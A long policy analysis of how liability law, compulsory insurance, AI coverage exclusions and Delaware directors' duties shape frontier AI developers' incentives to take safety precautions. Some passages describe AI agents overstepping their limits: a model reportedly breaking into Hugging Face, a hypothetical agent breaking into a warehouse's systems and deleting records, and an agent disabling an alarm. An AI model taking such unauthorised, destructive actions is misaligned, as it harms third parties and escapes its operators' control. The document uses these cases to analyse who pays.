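Whether insurers can observe care depends partly on how hard they try. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers often regulate safety better than governments do. An insurer can inspect a customer before selling a policy, charge less for good practice, refuse to pay if the customer breaks a condition, and study claims to learn what goes wrong. Unlike a government inspector, an insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk, and loses customers to competitors if it demands precautions that cost more than they save.

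Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, find that insurance can lead companies with few assets to take efficient care where fines and safety mandates do not, because small firms escape fines through bankruptcy and ignore the mandates. An insurer collects its premium before any accident, so a firm cannot avoid paying it by going bankrupt afterward.

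Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz reply in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers do much less to make their customers safer than the theory suggests. Finding out which precautions work is expensive, and rivals can copy the findings. An insurer can also profit without making its customers safer if it charges enough on average, and it can protect itself more cheaply by limiting or excluding coverage for risks it does not understand.

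These objections are stronger for AI catastrophes, which are rare, than for car accidents. A car insurer sees thousands of crashes a year and soon learns whether its prices are right. If the illustrative accident has a 1% chance each year, an insurer that never inspects the developer has an 82% chance of going twenty years without a claim. During that time it will look more profitable than a rival that pays for inspections. The insurer may also be a limited liability company that could not pay a claim of this size, and then compulsory insurance would only move the judgment-proof problem from the developer to the insurer.

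Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, offers a test, in a field close to AI, of whether insurers reward care. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), by Sasha Romanosky and three colleagues, examined the policies and price schedules that American insurers had filed with state regulators. Some insurers set prices mainly by a customer's size and industry, and some had looked to competitors' prices for guidance. Others asked about security and adjusted the premium accordingly. Good security might therefore lower a company's premium a lot with one insurer and hardly at all with another.

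Claims for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, rose sharply around 2020. Insurers responded by raising prices, and many began to refuse applicants who did not use multi-factor authentication, a second check on top of a password. This supports Ben-Shahar and Logue, but the insurers acted only after learning from a run of losses what to require, and insurers of AI catastrophes cannot wait to learn that way.

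Litigation can also keep information from insurers. Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods reported in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) that lawyers often direct the investigation of a breach and discourage investigators from writing down their findings, in case a plaintiff obtains them. Insurers then learn less about which defences failed. AI developers have the same reason to avoid written records, so liability may leave insurers without some of the evidence they need to price it. A statute could reduce this problem by letting developers share safety records with insurers but withhold them from plaintiffs, though victims would then find negligence harder to prove.

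### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The best evidence that premiums can change how careful people are comes from petrol stations. In the late 1980s, federal rules began to require owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks, usually with $1m of cover per leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that provided this cover for a flat fee, typically about $100 a year per tank, however old or rusty the tank was. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Illinois and Indiana kept their funds.

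*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks. After the switch, the share of sites with leaks fell by over 20% more in Michigan than in its neighbours. That amounts to more than 3,000 leaks avoided in eight years and over $400m saved in clean-up costs.

All three states required cover throughout, so the comparison isolates the effect of how insurers priced it. One private insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. The study estimates that a privately insured station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early, at a cost of about $2,700, while a station covered by a state fund would save nothing in premiums.

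About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from stations that stayed open and leaked less. The rest came from the closure of Michigan stations that had been more prone to leaks. The new premiums therefore seem to have encouraged care and led some of the riskiest sites to close.

The study follows only one state that switched, Michigan, which started with older tanks and more leaks than its neighbours. Michigan may therefore have benefited more than they did from a 1998 federal deadline for protecting tanks against rust. Owners with private insurance might also have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues doubt this, because the fine for failing to report a suspected leak was $11,000 a day and a buyer would normally test the soil before purchasing a station.

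It is less clear how far the result applies to AI. Insurers could learn a tank's age and material from a form, and thousands of leaks had shown which tanks were dangerous. No such form exists for a frontier model. The study is good evidence that companies respond to premiums that reflect their risk, but not that insurers would know what to charge an AI developer.

### Oil wells in Texas

In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring all oil and gas operators to post a bond or similar security, so that they would have to cover at least some of their environmental costs even if they went bankrupt. A company with ten wells or fewer had to post $25,000. The rule took effect for each company when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose when to comply.

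The economist Judson Boomhower used this timing to measure the effects. According to his *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, the share of companies leaving the industry rose by five to seven percentage points that year. Among the smallest fifth of companies, 28% left, up from 17% the year before. About 7% of the largest fifth left, the same rate as before.

| Outcome in Texas | Change after the requirement |
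|---|---|
| Abandoned wells left by departing companies, per site operated | −65% |
| Violations of rules protecting water | −22% to −24% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well), per active drilling rig | −69% |

The estimate for blowouts is the least certain because it uses monthly totals for the whole state. When Boomhower compared Texas with Louisiana, which had no such reform, the estimated fall in blowouts was 51%. He also checked the other oil and gas rules that Texas changed in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural.

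Part of the improvement came from companies leaving the market rather than from greater care by those that stayed. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that the sureties based their prices on a driller's finances and safety record. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left, so production moved to larger companies that followed the rules. Large drillers' own violations hardly changed. This matches Shavell's theory, in which a requirement matters most to companies with little to lose. A mandate for AI developers would likewise affect small developers and thinly funded subsidiaries more than a company like Alphabet.

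But the Texas rule has not solved the problem. The number of orphaned wells, which have no known or solvent owner, grew by 37% in a year to more than 12,000 in April 2026, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*. One reason is that companies sell old wells to smaller companies that may never pay to seal them. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman treat such sales as a way to avoid environmental liability. Their data cover four states, and NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports that idle wells that had changed hands were five percentage points less likely to have been sealed five years later. Sealing a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, so a $25,000 bond may not pay for even one.

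An AI developer could do something similar by selling a risky model to a company with few assets. An insurance mandate would need to apply to the new owner too, and the seller should perhaps remain liable until the buyer has cover. The required cover would also have to rise with the cost of the potential harm. Federal law has required trucking companies to carry $750,000 of cover for ordinary freight since 1985, and the figure has not risen with prices.

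### Mandates for AI developers

Weil would make the required cover grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model could write simple software might need very little, while one whose model could break into a power company's network might need $100bn. At the illustrative 1% risk, the premium would be $1bn a year, so the developer would have good reason to remove the ability or delay the release. It would also have a reason to want a low score on the test that sets the requirement, so independent testers would have to run the tests, and developers should not be able to choose their testers.

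The requirement should also apply before release. The model that broke into Hugging Face was an internal research model, so a mandate tied to sales would not have applied to it. Requiring insurance before training or risky internal tests would in effect give insurers a veto, because a developer that no insurer would cover could not legally proceed. A separate problem is that insurers might not sell such policies.

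Requiring deployers to carry insurance could also help. If the heating company whose agent disabled the alarm had carried $10m of insurance, its insurer would have paid its $8m share of the courier's damages. The developer would then have paid only its own $2m share under joint liability, and the courier would have recovered everything under either rule. Developers might therefore support compulsory insurance for their customers while opposing it for themselves.

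An insurance mandate cannot make up for weak liability law, because an insurer prices only what its customer might have to pay. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this objection in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, addressed to a group advising California on frontier AI. The group's draft had suggested that encouraging insurance could lead the market to put more weight on public safety. Weil and Arnold replied that developers who don't expect to be liable have no reason to buy cover, and that requiring them to buy it would not help because the premiums would no longer track the harm. They asked the group to recommend clear liability rules alongside insurance, especially for harm to people who do not use the product.

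The table shows how much their objection matters. It assumes that the $40bn developer has $100bn of cover and that the insurer can see the precaution perfectly.

| Liability law (illustrative figures) | Premium without the precaution | Premium with it | Total yearly saving from the $300m precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, victims always win | $1bn | $500m | $700m |
| Strict liability, 40% chance of a successful suit | $400m | $200m | $280m |
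| Negligence, courts notice the omission 10% of the time | $100m | $0 | $140m |
| Complete safe harbour | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The company takes the precaution only under the first rule. Under negligence, the insurer knows exactly what the developer failed to do, but it pays only when a court finds out, so it has little reason to charge for an omission that courts rarely notice. Compulsory insurance therefore works much better with strict liability than with negligence, and a safe harbour like the one proposed in Illinois would leave it with almost no role.

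Weil and Arnold compare liability for AI with a carbon price, which makes companies pay for the damage their emissions do. They reject a tax on AI risk because nobody can measure that risk in advance. But an insurer also has to measure it in advance to set a premium that rewards care. Weil and Arnold accept that some AI risks are hard to model, which could limit what insurance achieves. Unlike a tax office, an insurer loses its own money if it charges too little, so it has a reason to look for better estimates or refuse cover.

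## What insurers cover and exclude

A compulsory insurance law works only if insurers sell the cover it requires. In 2026, many American insurers were asking for permission to stop covering AI. More than 60 insurance groups have filed AI exclusions with state regulators, who have approved over 80% of such requests, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

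### Which policy answers which claim

Businesses buy separate policies for different kinds of claim. General liability insurance covers injuries to other people, damage to their physical property, and a few other wrongs, such as defamation in advertising. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions, mainly covers clients' financial losses from mistakes in the company's work. Cyber insurance covers a company's own costs after a hack, and usually claims by people whose data the hack exposed. Directors and officers (D&O) insurance covers claims against directors and officers personally.

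Cover for AI is "silent" if the policy neither expressly includes nor excludes it. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 industry report described in Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The company behind the report, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells AI insurance. Some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and see them as a way to sell new policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

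Silent cover weakens deterrence even when the insurer pays, because an insurer that never asks about AI can't reward careful companies with lower premiums. It is also unreliable, because a business may not learn that its insurer disputes the cover until it makes a claim, as Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* warns. In an October 2025 survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, more than 60% of medium-sized and large firms believed, perhaps wrongly in some cases, that their policies already covered risks from generative AI. In February 2026, according to Allen, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

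### An agent that damages a stranger's systems

Suppose a small software company uses an AI agent to schedule deliveries. To finish a task, the agent breaks into the computers of a food warehouse that has never dealt with the company. The agent switches off the refrigeration and separately deletes the stock records. The warehouse loses $1m of food, spends $1m rebuilding its records and loses $3m of business.

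The software company's general liability insurer would probably have to pay for the food because it is physical property, although the insurer might dispute whether a break-in was an accident. It probably wouldn't pay for the records, because standard American policies do not treat electronic data as tangible property.

An AI exclusion could remove even the cover for the food. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three exclusions offered since January 2026 by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Another removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products and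 completed work. The software company could argue that an exclusion for generative AI does not apply because its agent caused the damage by acting, not by generating anything. ISO's parent company confirmed in July that ISO was drafting exclusions for AI agents, which suggests some doubt about whether the current wording excludes them.

Professional liability insurers usually leave physical damage to general liability policies, so this insurer would probably refuse to pay for the food. It might pay for the records and the lost business if the policy covers claims by people who are not clients. But some insurers now exclude errors by AI, according to Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*. The insurer W.R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, it would let the insurer refuse to pay if the warehouse merely alleged that AI was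 used. Courts may not read it that way. Such exclusions could make some companies' cover illusory, according to the blog Policyholder Pulse.

The software company's cyber policy mainly covers failures of its own security, and nobody broke into its systems. Allen explains that the policy also may not cover what a rogue agent does if the definition of "user" includes only employees and contractors.

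The warehouse could claim on its own cyber insurance, but most current policies cover only incidents caused by an unauthorised person or by malicious code that a person deployed, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*. Hugging Face, which has not disclosed a claim, would have the same difficulty if it claimed for the break-in by OpenAI's models. If the warehouse's insurer did pay, it could normally sue the software company or the model's developer to recover the money.

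| Loss (illustrative figures) | Software company's general liability policy | Its professional liability policy | Its cyber policy | Warehouse's cyber policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruined food, $1m | Probably, unless AI is excluded | Usually not | Usually not | Usually not |
| Rebuilding the records, $1m | Usually not | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Lost business, $3m | Only the part due to the ruined food, unless AI is excluded | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

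Fenwick points out that cover generally depends on the legal nature of the claim, not the technology involved. The warehouse's lawyers would therefore want to emphasise the ruined food and say as little as possible about AI, but they could hardly explain what the software company did wrong without mentioning its agent.

If every insurer refuses, the software company owes the $5m itself. A company that can pay then has more reason to supervise its agents than it had under silent cover. If it can't pay, the warehouse will probably seek payment from the developer, which may owe the full amount under joint liability. Exclusions in deployers' policies can therefore increase what developers pay.

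### The market at the end of 2026

It is unclear how widely insurers use the exclusions. An insurer that files one doesn't have to use it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. A lawyer told Jergler in July that nobody would know how widely the forms were being used until policies came up for renewal. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by 13 November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. But Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026) found in April that many traditional policies still covered a number of AI risks. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions, and described a similar mixture of express cover, silent cover and exclusions.

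Allen's count of 90 exclusions overstates how far insurers have retreated from covering AI risks. He uses a Geneva Association chart of 14 AI risks and eight kinds of policy, which gives 112 combinations. Many of the exclusions have nothing to do with AI. D&O insurance, for instance, doesn't normally cover bodily injury, whatever the cause. The association also adapted the chart from work that the insurance broker Aon did in 2023, before ISO introduced its exclusions.

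Several insurers sell dedicated AI cover, but even a $50m policy would pay only one four-thousandth of the illustrative $200bn loss. Armilla covers failures such as inaccurate output, up to $25m per customer. AIUC offers up to $50m of cover to companies whose AI agents meet its safety standard, with outside tests every quarter. These tests let AIUC observe precautions, which most insurers cannot do. Munich Re has sold a policy since 2018 that pays if a model performs worse than an agreed standard, and CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026.

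Developers have more cover, but not nearly enough. OpenAI had reportedly obtained about $300m of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, although Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that the figure is disputed. The company was considering setting aside some of its roughly $60bn of investor funds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

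OpenAI and Anthropic have also explored captives, which are insurance companies that a business owns and funds to insure itself. A captive creates little moral hazard because the business still bears its own losses. But it adds no new money for victims unless it buys cover from outside insurers.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic says in its October 2026 prospectus that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It warns that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and that insurers may lack the expertise to cover such harm (reported in EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing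 Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder suits, so these warnings are not estimates. But Kevin Kalinich of Aon, whose business is finding cover for clients, has also said that insurers don't have enough capacity to cover developers of frontier models. The warnings could help accident victims, because they would make it hard for Anthropic to argue that nobody could have foreseen a catastrophe.

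Insurance has already fallen short for a much smaller loss. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5bn to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025). Sellers reports that, according to the prospectus, insurance did not fully cover the settlement.

### Why insurers refuse

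The first problem is the lack of loss history. An insurer knows roughly what a warehouse fire costs, but the generative AI losses that Allen lists range from 812 Canadian dollars, in the Air Canada chatbot case, to $1.5bn, in Anthropic's copyright settlement. Models also change quickly, so last year's claims may be of little use in predicting next year's. Insurers can't test some of the most capable models, because developers restrict access to them.

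Insurers will gradually get better data from ordinary claims. Two professors of insurance law, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", and they expect a market to develop as it did for cyber insurance. They may well be right about everyday accidents. But an insurer could not learn from thousands of claims over chatbot errors whether the yearly chance of a $200bn accident is 1% or 0.1%.

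Insurers also worry that one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells $10m of cover to each of 1,000 companies, and each company has a 1% chance each year of claiming the full amount. The insurer expects to pay $100m a year. If the companies' accidents are unrelated, it will pay more than $200m in fewer than one year in 500. If the companies all use the same model and a single flaw affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10bn in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer now needs access to $10bn. If investors want 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the cost is $500m a year, five times the expected claims.

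An insurer can limit its losses from a flaw in any one model by selling less cover to that model's users, much as a property insurer limits its business in a single flood plain. But only a few companies supply frontier models, so these limits would soon restrict how much cover it could sell. The developer's precautions matter most for a shared flaw, but deployers' insurers have no contract with the developer and can influence it only by charging less to companies that use safer models.

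The third problem is the size of the largest losses. An insurer that knew the exact probability of the illustrative accident, and faced no other claims that year, could still be unable to pay $200bn. In recent years, natural disasters worldwide have cost insurers somewhat more than $100bn a year in total. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer AI cover in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates. That would cover many serious accidents but only a small part of the illustrative loss.

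### A duty to buy what nobody sells

If a state required frontier developers to carry $100bn of insurance cover and no insurer would sell it, strict enforcement would amount to a ban on frontier AI development.

Insurers may refuse to cover a model because they lack capital, even when the model is worth releasing. Suppose that the illustrative model, with the $300m precaution, provides $5bn of benefits a year and leaves $1bn of expected harm. Society would gain $3.7bn a year from releasing it, but a law that bans uninsured models would forbid the release if insurers refused to cover it.

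If only one or two insurers sell the cover, they effectively decide who may develop frontier AI. Allen recalls that the United States government used this kind of power in 2012, when it cut Iran's oil exports by denying insurance to tankers. For AI, the power would belong to insurers, which voters cannot remove and which receive little of the benefit from a useful model.

Insurers may also be too lenient. If the required cover were only $1bn, an insurer would lose no more than that in the $200bn accident. The $300m precaution would then reduce the insurer's expected payout by $5m a year, so the insurer would have little reason to insist on the precaution and risk losing the customer.

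Regulators may avoid both results by lowering the requirement to what the market sells, or by accepting a captive insurer. The law then has little practical effect. If the $40bn developer needs only $300m of cover, the precaution reduces a fair premium by $1.5m a year. Even with the $200m it already saves the company in expected losses, that is too little to justify the precaution's $300m cost.

A legislature could instead require developers to buy as much cover as insurers will sell on reasonable terms, so that the requirement grows with the market. American law already does this for large nuclear reactors. But until the market is much bigger, most of a developer's incentive to prevent a catastrophe would have to come from the risk of losing its own assets or from penalties for smaller accidents.

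### The CSIS proposals

Allen is more worried that scarce insurance will slow the adoption of AI. He argues that many businesses will treat an activity they can't insure almost as if it were illegal. That is plausible for a hospital or a small supplier whose customers insist on cover, but less convincing for developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic have grown enormously with little insurance. Slower adoption may also have benefits. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* predicts that insurers' reluctance will give the industry a reason to develop clearer safety standards.

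Allen makes four proposals:

- a national database of AI incidents, with voluntary anonymous reports and compulsory reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure
- a group of federal and state officials to recommend limits on exclusions, map the gaps in cover and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI
- a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that exceed what insurers and an industry fund can pay
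- government licences for independent organisations that check AI systems against safety standards

The database would address the lack of loss history, and reports of near misses might help insurers estimate the risk of rare catastrophes. But the database conflicts with Weil's plan for punitive damages, because companies will report near misses only if doing so is safe, and Weil wants courts to make them pay billions for some of the same events. Allen would also keep plaintiffs from obtaining the compulsory reports.

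The deadline would reduce silent cover. Lloyd's of London imposed a similar deadline for cyber risks from 2019. Allen accepts that some insurers would respond with new exclusions, but he expects buyers who can see a gap in their cover to demand policies that fill it.

Fathom, a non-profit that also paid for Allen's research, proposed the independent checks. Connecticut has passed a voluntary pilot, due to begin in July 2027, in which a successful check will count as evidence in civil suits. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own checkers, much as banks shopped around for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that checkers would need a public licence and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but a checker that fails too many systems could still lose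 customers to a more lenient one.

The legal protection a company gets for passing a safety check could do more harm than a lenient checker. Under the Ohio bill, a company whose system passes is presumed not liable for the harms the check covers. A victim can overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, or evidence that the company misled the checker or concealed a serious risk it discovered later. If the safety standard omitted the precaution in the example, a developer that had passed would save almost nothing in expected damages by taking it.

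## What directors owe, and to whom

The board of directors has the final say on whether a developer spends $300m a year on the illustrative precaution, though it leaves most decisions to officers such as the chief executive. If the board refuses and a catastrophe follows, shareholders could claim that the directors damaged the company, and victims could claim that a particular director or officer injured them. These claims rest on different duties, so a defence that works against shareholders may fail against victims.

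### Duties to the company

Directors and officers of a Delaware company owe the same duties to the company and its shareholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before making decisions, and courts find a breach only for gross negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit rather than their own.

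Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors were well informed when they made a decision, acted in good faith and honestly believed it would benefit the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts this presumption, the court does not consider whether the decision was wise. Companies make money by taking risks, and a judge who knows that a risk turned out badly may find it hard to see why anyone took it.

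The rule protects decisions, but sometimes directors make no decision because they never hear of the problem. The *Caremark* case (1996) concerned a healthcare company that had paid about $250m over illegal payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. Delaware's supreme court adopted this oversight duty in 2006. Directors breach it if they set up no reporting system, or if they consciously fail to monitor the one they have. Either way, the claimant must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. In 2023 a Delaware judge held that officers owe an oversight duty too, generally within their own area of work, so the head of safety at an AI company would owe one for safety.

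### What a shareholder has to prove

Shareholders usually enforce these duties through a derivative suit, which they bring on the company's behalf. Any damages go to the company. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so a shareholder who wants to bypass the board must first give specific reasons to doubt that a majority of the directors could decide impartially.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) shows what this takes. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had five positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew about them, but according to the complaint the board first discussed the problem in February 2015, after a recall had begun. Three people died, and the company shut all its plants, laid off over a third of its staff, and had to raise money on terms that diluted its shareholders' stakes.

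A lower court dismissed the suit. On the claim against two executives, it doubted the impartiality of only seven directors, one short of a majority. Delaware's supreme court also doubted an eighth, a retired finance chief who owed his career to the chief executive's family. The family had led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him.

On the oversight claim, the court noted that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers report on it. The directors replied that the company followed food regulations, that government inspectors visited regularly, and that managers discussed operations at board meetings. The court answered that this showed what managers did, not that the board had its own system for monitoring safety. Directors have wide discretion over the design of such a system, but these directors had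 to try to create one because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream.

The Boeing case followed two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. In 2021, a judge allowed an oversight claim against the directors to proceed after finding that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. *Boeing* (2021), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, places the ruling in a series of cases where product-safety disasters exposed independent directors to personal liability. The directors settled for $237.5m, which their insurers paid. The crashes cost Boeing more than $20bn, so the settlement recovered about 1% of the company's loss.

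Both rulings came at an early stage, when a court assumes that the shareholder's allegations are true. Other suits have failed at that stage even though customers died. General Motors sold cars with faulty ignition switches that killed people, but it had a system for reporting risks to its board. The judge dismissed the shareholders' claim because it amounted to a complaint that the system should have been better.

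Oversight claims over ordinary business risk are even harder to win. Citigroup lost billions of dollars on mortgages to risky borrowers, and its shareholders argued that falling house prices and failing lenders should have warned the directors. A judge dismissed the oversight claim in 2009. The board's audit and risk committee had met 23 times in two years, and the supposed warnings were signs of a bad market, not of misconduct at the bank. The judge wrote that directors are not personally liable for "failure to predict the future", as quoted in Wachtell Lipton's *Chancery Court Affirms Business Judgment Rule Protection in Dismissing Allegations*. The title of Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Citigroup* (2009) uses both "birth announcement" and "obituary", because the ruling recognised a duty to oversee business risk but made it very hard to enforce.

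### A law to obey or a cost to accept

Delaware directors may take large business risks, but they may not knowingly make the company break the law, even if the fines would be smaller than the profits. In 1984, the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished between a sanction, which punishes people for doing something forbidden, and a price, which they pay for doing something allowed. What directors owe their company therefore depends partly on which of the two a law imposes.

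If a safety statute required the $300m precaution, directors who knowingly skipped it would be making the company break the law, and the business judgment rule would not protect them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI comes close, because it requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. A board that knows the company is ignoring its own framework can't treat that as a business decision. But the company writes the framework, so directors may prefer a vague one that is easy to follow.

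Negligence law also sets a standard of conduct, but a vaguer one. A board can ask whether the company is taking reasonable care and compare its precautions with those of other laboratories. It is less clear that directors act in bad faith if they skip a precaution after their lawyers warn that a jury might call the omission careless. Because the standard is so unsettled, a shareholder would struggle to prove that the directors knew they were breaching it.

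Strict liability looks more like a price, because the developer may release the model but must pay for any harm it causes. A board that expects the company to pay damages one day has not decided to break any law, just as a bank's board has not when it expects some loans to go bad.

Suppose the safety staff of the $40bn developer warn its board that a new model could cause the illustrative accident, and recommend the $300m precaution. The table compares the likely strength of an oversight claim, if the accident happens, against a board that heard the warning and declined the precaution and against one that had no system for hearing about safety.

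| Outside law | Board had no system for hearing about safety | Board heard the warning and declined the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Statute requires the precaution | Strong | Strong |
| Negligence | Fairly strong | Uncertain |
| Strict liability | Fairly strong | Weak |

Under strict liability, the second board's decision to decline the precaution would look disloyal only if the company could pay for the accident. It can't, so the decision makes shareholders $100m a year better off, at a cost to society of $700m. A duty to serve shareholders therefore gives directors the same incentive to skip precautions that limited liability gives shareholders.

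A shareholder could object that the courts in *Marchand* and the Boeing case cared about deadly risks, not only about broken rules, and that mass death is unlike an ordinary business risk such as a fall in house prices. A statute that declared frontier AI abnormally dangerous would help the shareholder, because directors could not deny that safety was central to the business. This is a good argument that the board must have a system for hearing about catastrophic risk under any liability rule, but a weaker one that the board must act on what it hears. The *Marchand* court said expressly that it was not judging how well a monitoring system worked, and a board that discusses a danger at length and accepts it has monitored it.

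The oversight duty is therefore likely to lead an AI company to set up a safety committee, receive regular reports and keep careful minutes. These measures help because directors who understand a risk may choose to reduce it. But they cost far less than $300m a year, and a board can do all of this and still refuse the precaution.

The business judgment rule also protects a board that chooses to be careful. If the directors spend the $300m, a shareholder who challenges the spending as wasteful will almost certainly lose in court, because the directors can say that a reputation for safety attracts customers and staff. Corporate law permits directors of an ordinary company to take the precaution but rarely requires them to. Directors of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, must also weigh the interests of outsiders.

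### What protects directors from paying

A Delaware company's charter can include a clause that waives damages for breach of the duty of care. Vick, in *Cooking Caremark?*, calls such clauses "ubiquitous" for directors. The legislature first allowed them in 1986, when insurance for directors had become scarce and expensive, and extended them to senior officers in August 2022.

Under the Delaware Code's *Contents of certificate of incorporation* (2024), this waiver cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. For officers, it also cannot cover claims brought by the company or on its behalf. A shareholder could therefore bring a derivative suit against a chief executive for gross negligence over a release, but could usually recover damages from the directors only by proving something worse, such as bad faith. The waiver cannot cover the oversight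 duty because that duty is part of the duty of loyalty, which is also why a breach is so hard to prove.

The company can also promise to pay a director's legal costs and damages. Under the Delaware Code, it may cover a judgment won by an outsider if the director acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was not against the company's interests. In a derivative suit, it may cover only the director's expenses, because any damages would go to the company itself.

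The part of directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance usually called Side A pays the director when the company can't or won't. Side B covers claims that the company has agreed to pay for its directors, and Side C covers claims against the company itself, according to Blank Rome's *Del. Passes Legislation Approving Use of Captive Insurance for Non-Indemnifiable D&O Loss*. Delaware lets the company buy insurance even for damages that it isn't allowed to pay directly.

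Since 2022, Delaware has allowed a company to insure its directors through its own captive insurer (Morgan Lewis, *Delaware Fully Embraces Captive Insurance as an Option to Protect Directors*, 2022). The statute excludes some conduct, including knowing violations of the law established by a final court ruling, but most suits settle before any such ruling. If a captive pays the settlement of a derivative suit, the money comes from the company and returns to it, so the directors pay nothing and the shareholders are no better off.

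Directors are so well protected that they rarely pay damages themselves. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner (2006) found 13 cases in about 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies (those who are not also managers) had paid damages or settlements from their own pockets. A director can still lose a board seat and a good reputation, which may matter more to someone rich than a small chance of paying damages.

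A catastrophe that bankrupted the developer would change who benefits from an oversight claim. The claim would belong to the bankruptcy estate, so money recovered from directors would go to creditors, including the victims. If the developer had $500m of D&O cover and the insurers paid all of it, victims owed $200bn would still receive at most a quarter of a cent per dollar.

### When victims can sue an officer

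Victims can't sue directors for breaching duties owed to the company, but they can sue anyone who personally committed a tort against them. An executive who takes part in a tort is liable along with the company, just as a delivery driver who runs over a pedestrian is liable along with the employer. Limited liability is no defence, because it protects people from the company's debts and not from their own wrongs. The Delaware Code's protection for shareholders makes an exception for "their own conduct or acts".

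To hold an officer personally liable, the victim must show that the officer personally directed, authorised or took part in the wrongful conduct, and usually that the officer was at fault. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a woman in a California apartment complex had put up extra outdoor lights after a burglary. The directors of the owners' association ordered her to disconnect them, which also cut off her other outdoor lighting. An intruder attacked her that night. California's supreme court held that she could sue the directors personally for negligence, because they allegedly knew of the danger and made the decision that increased it.

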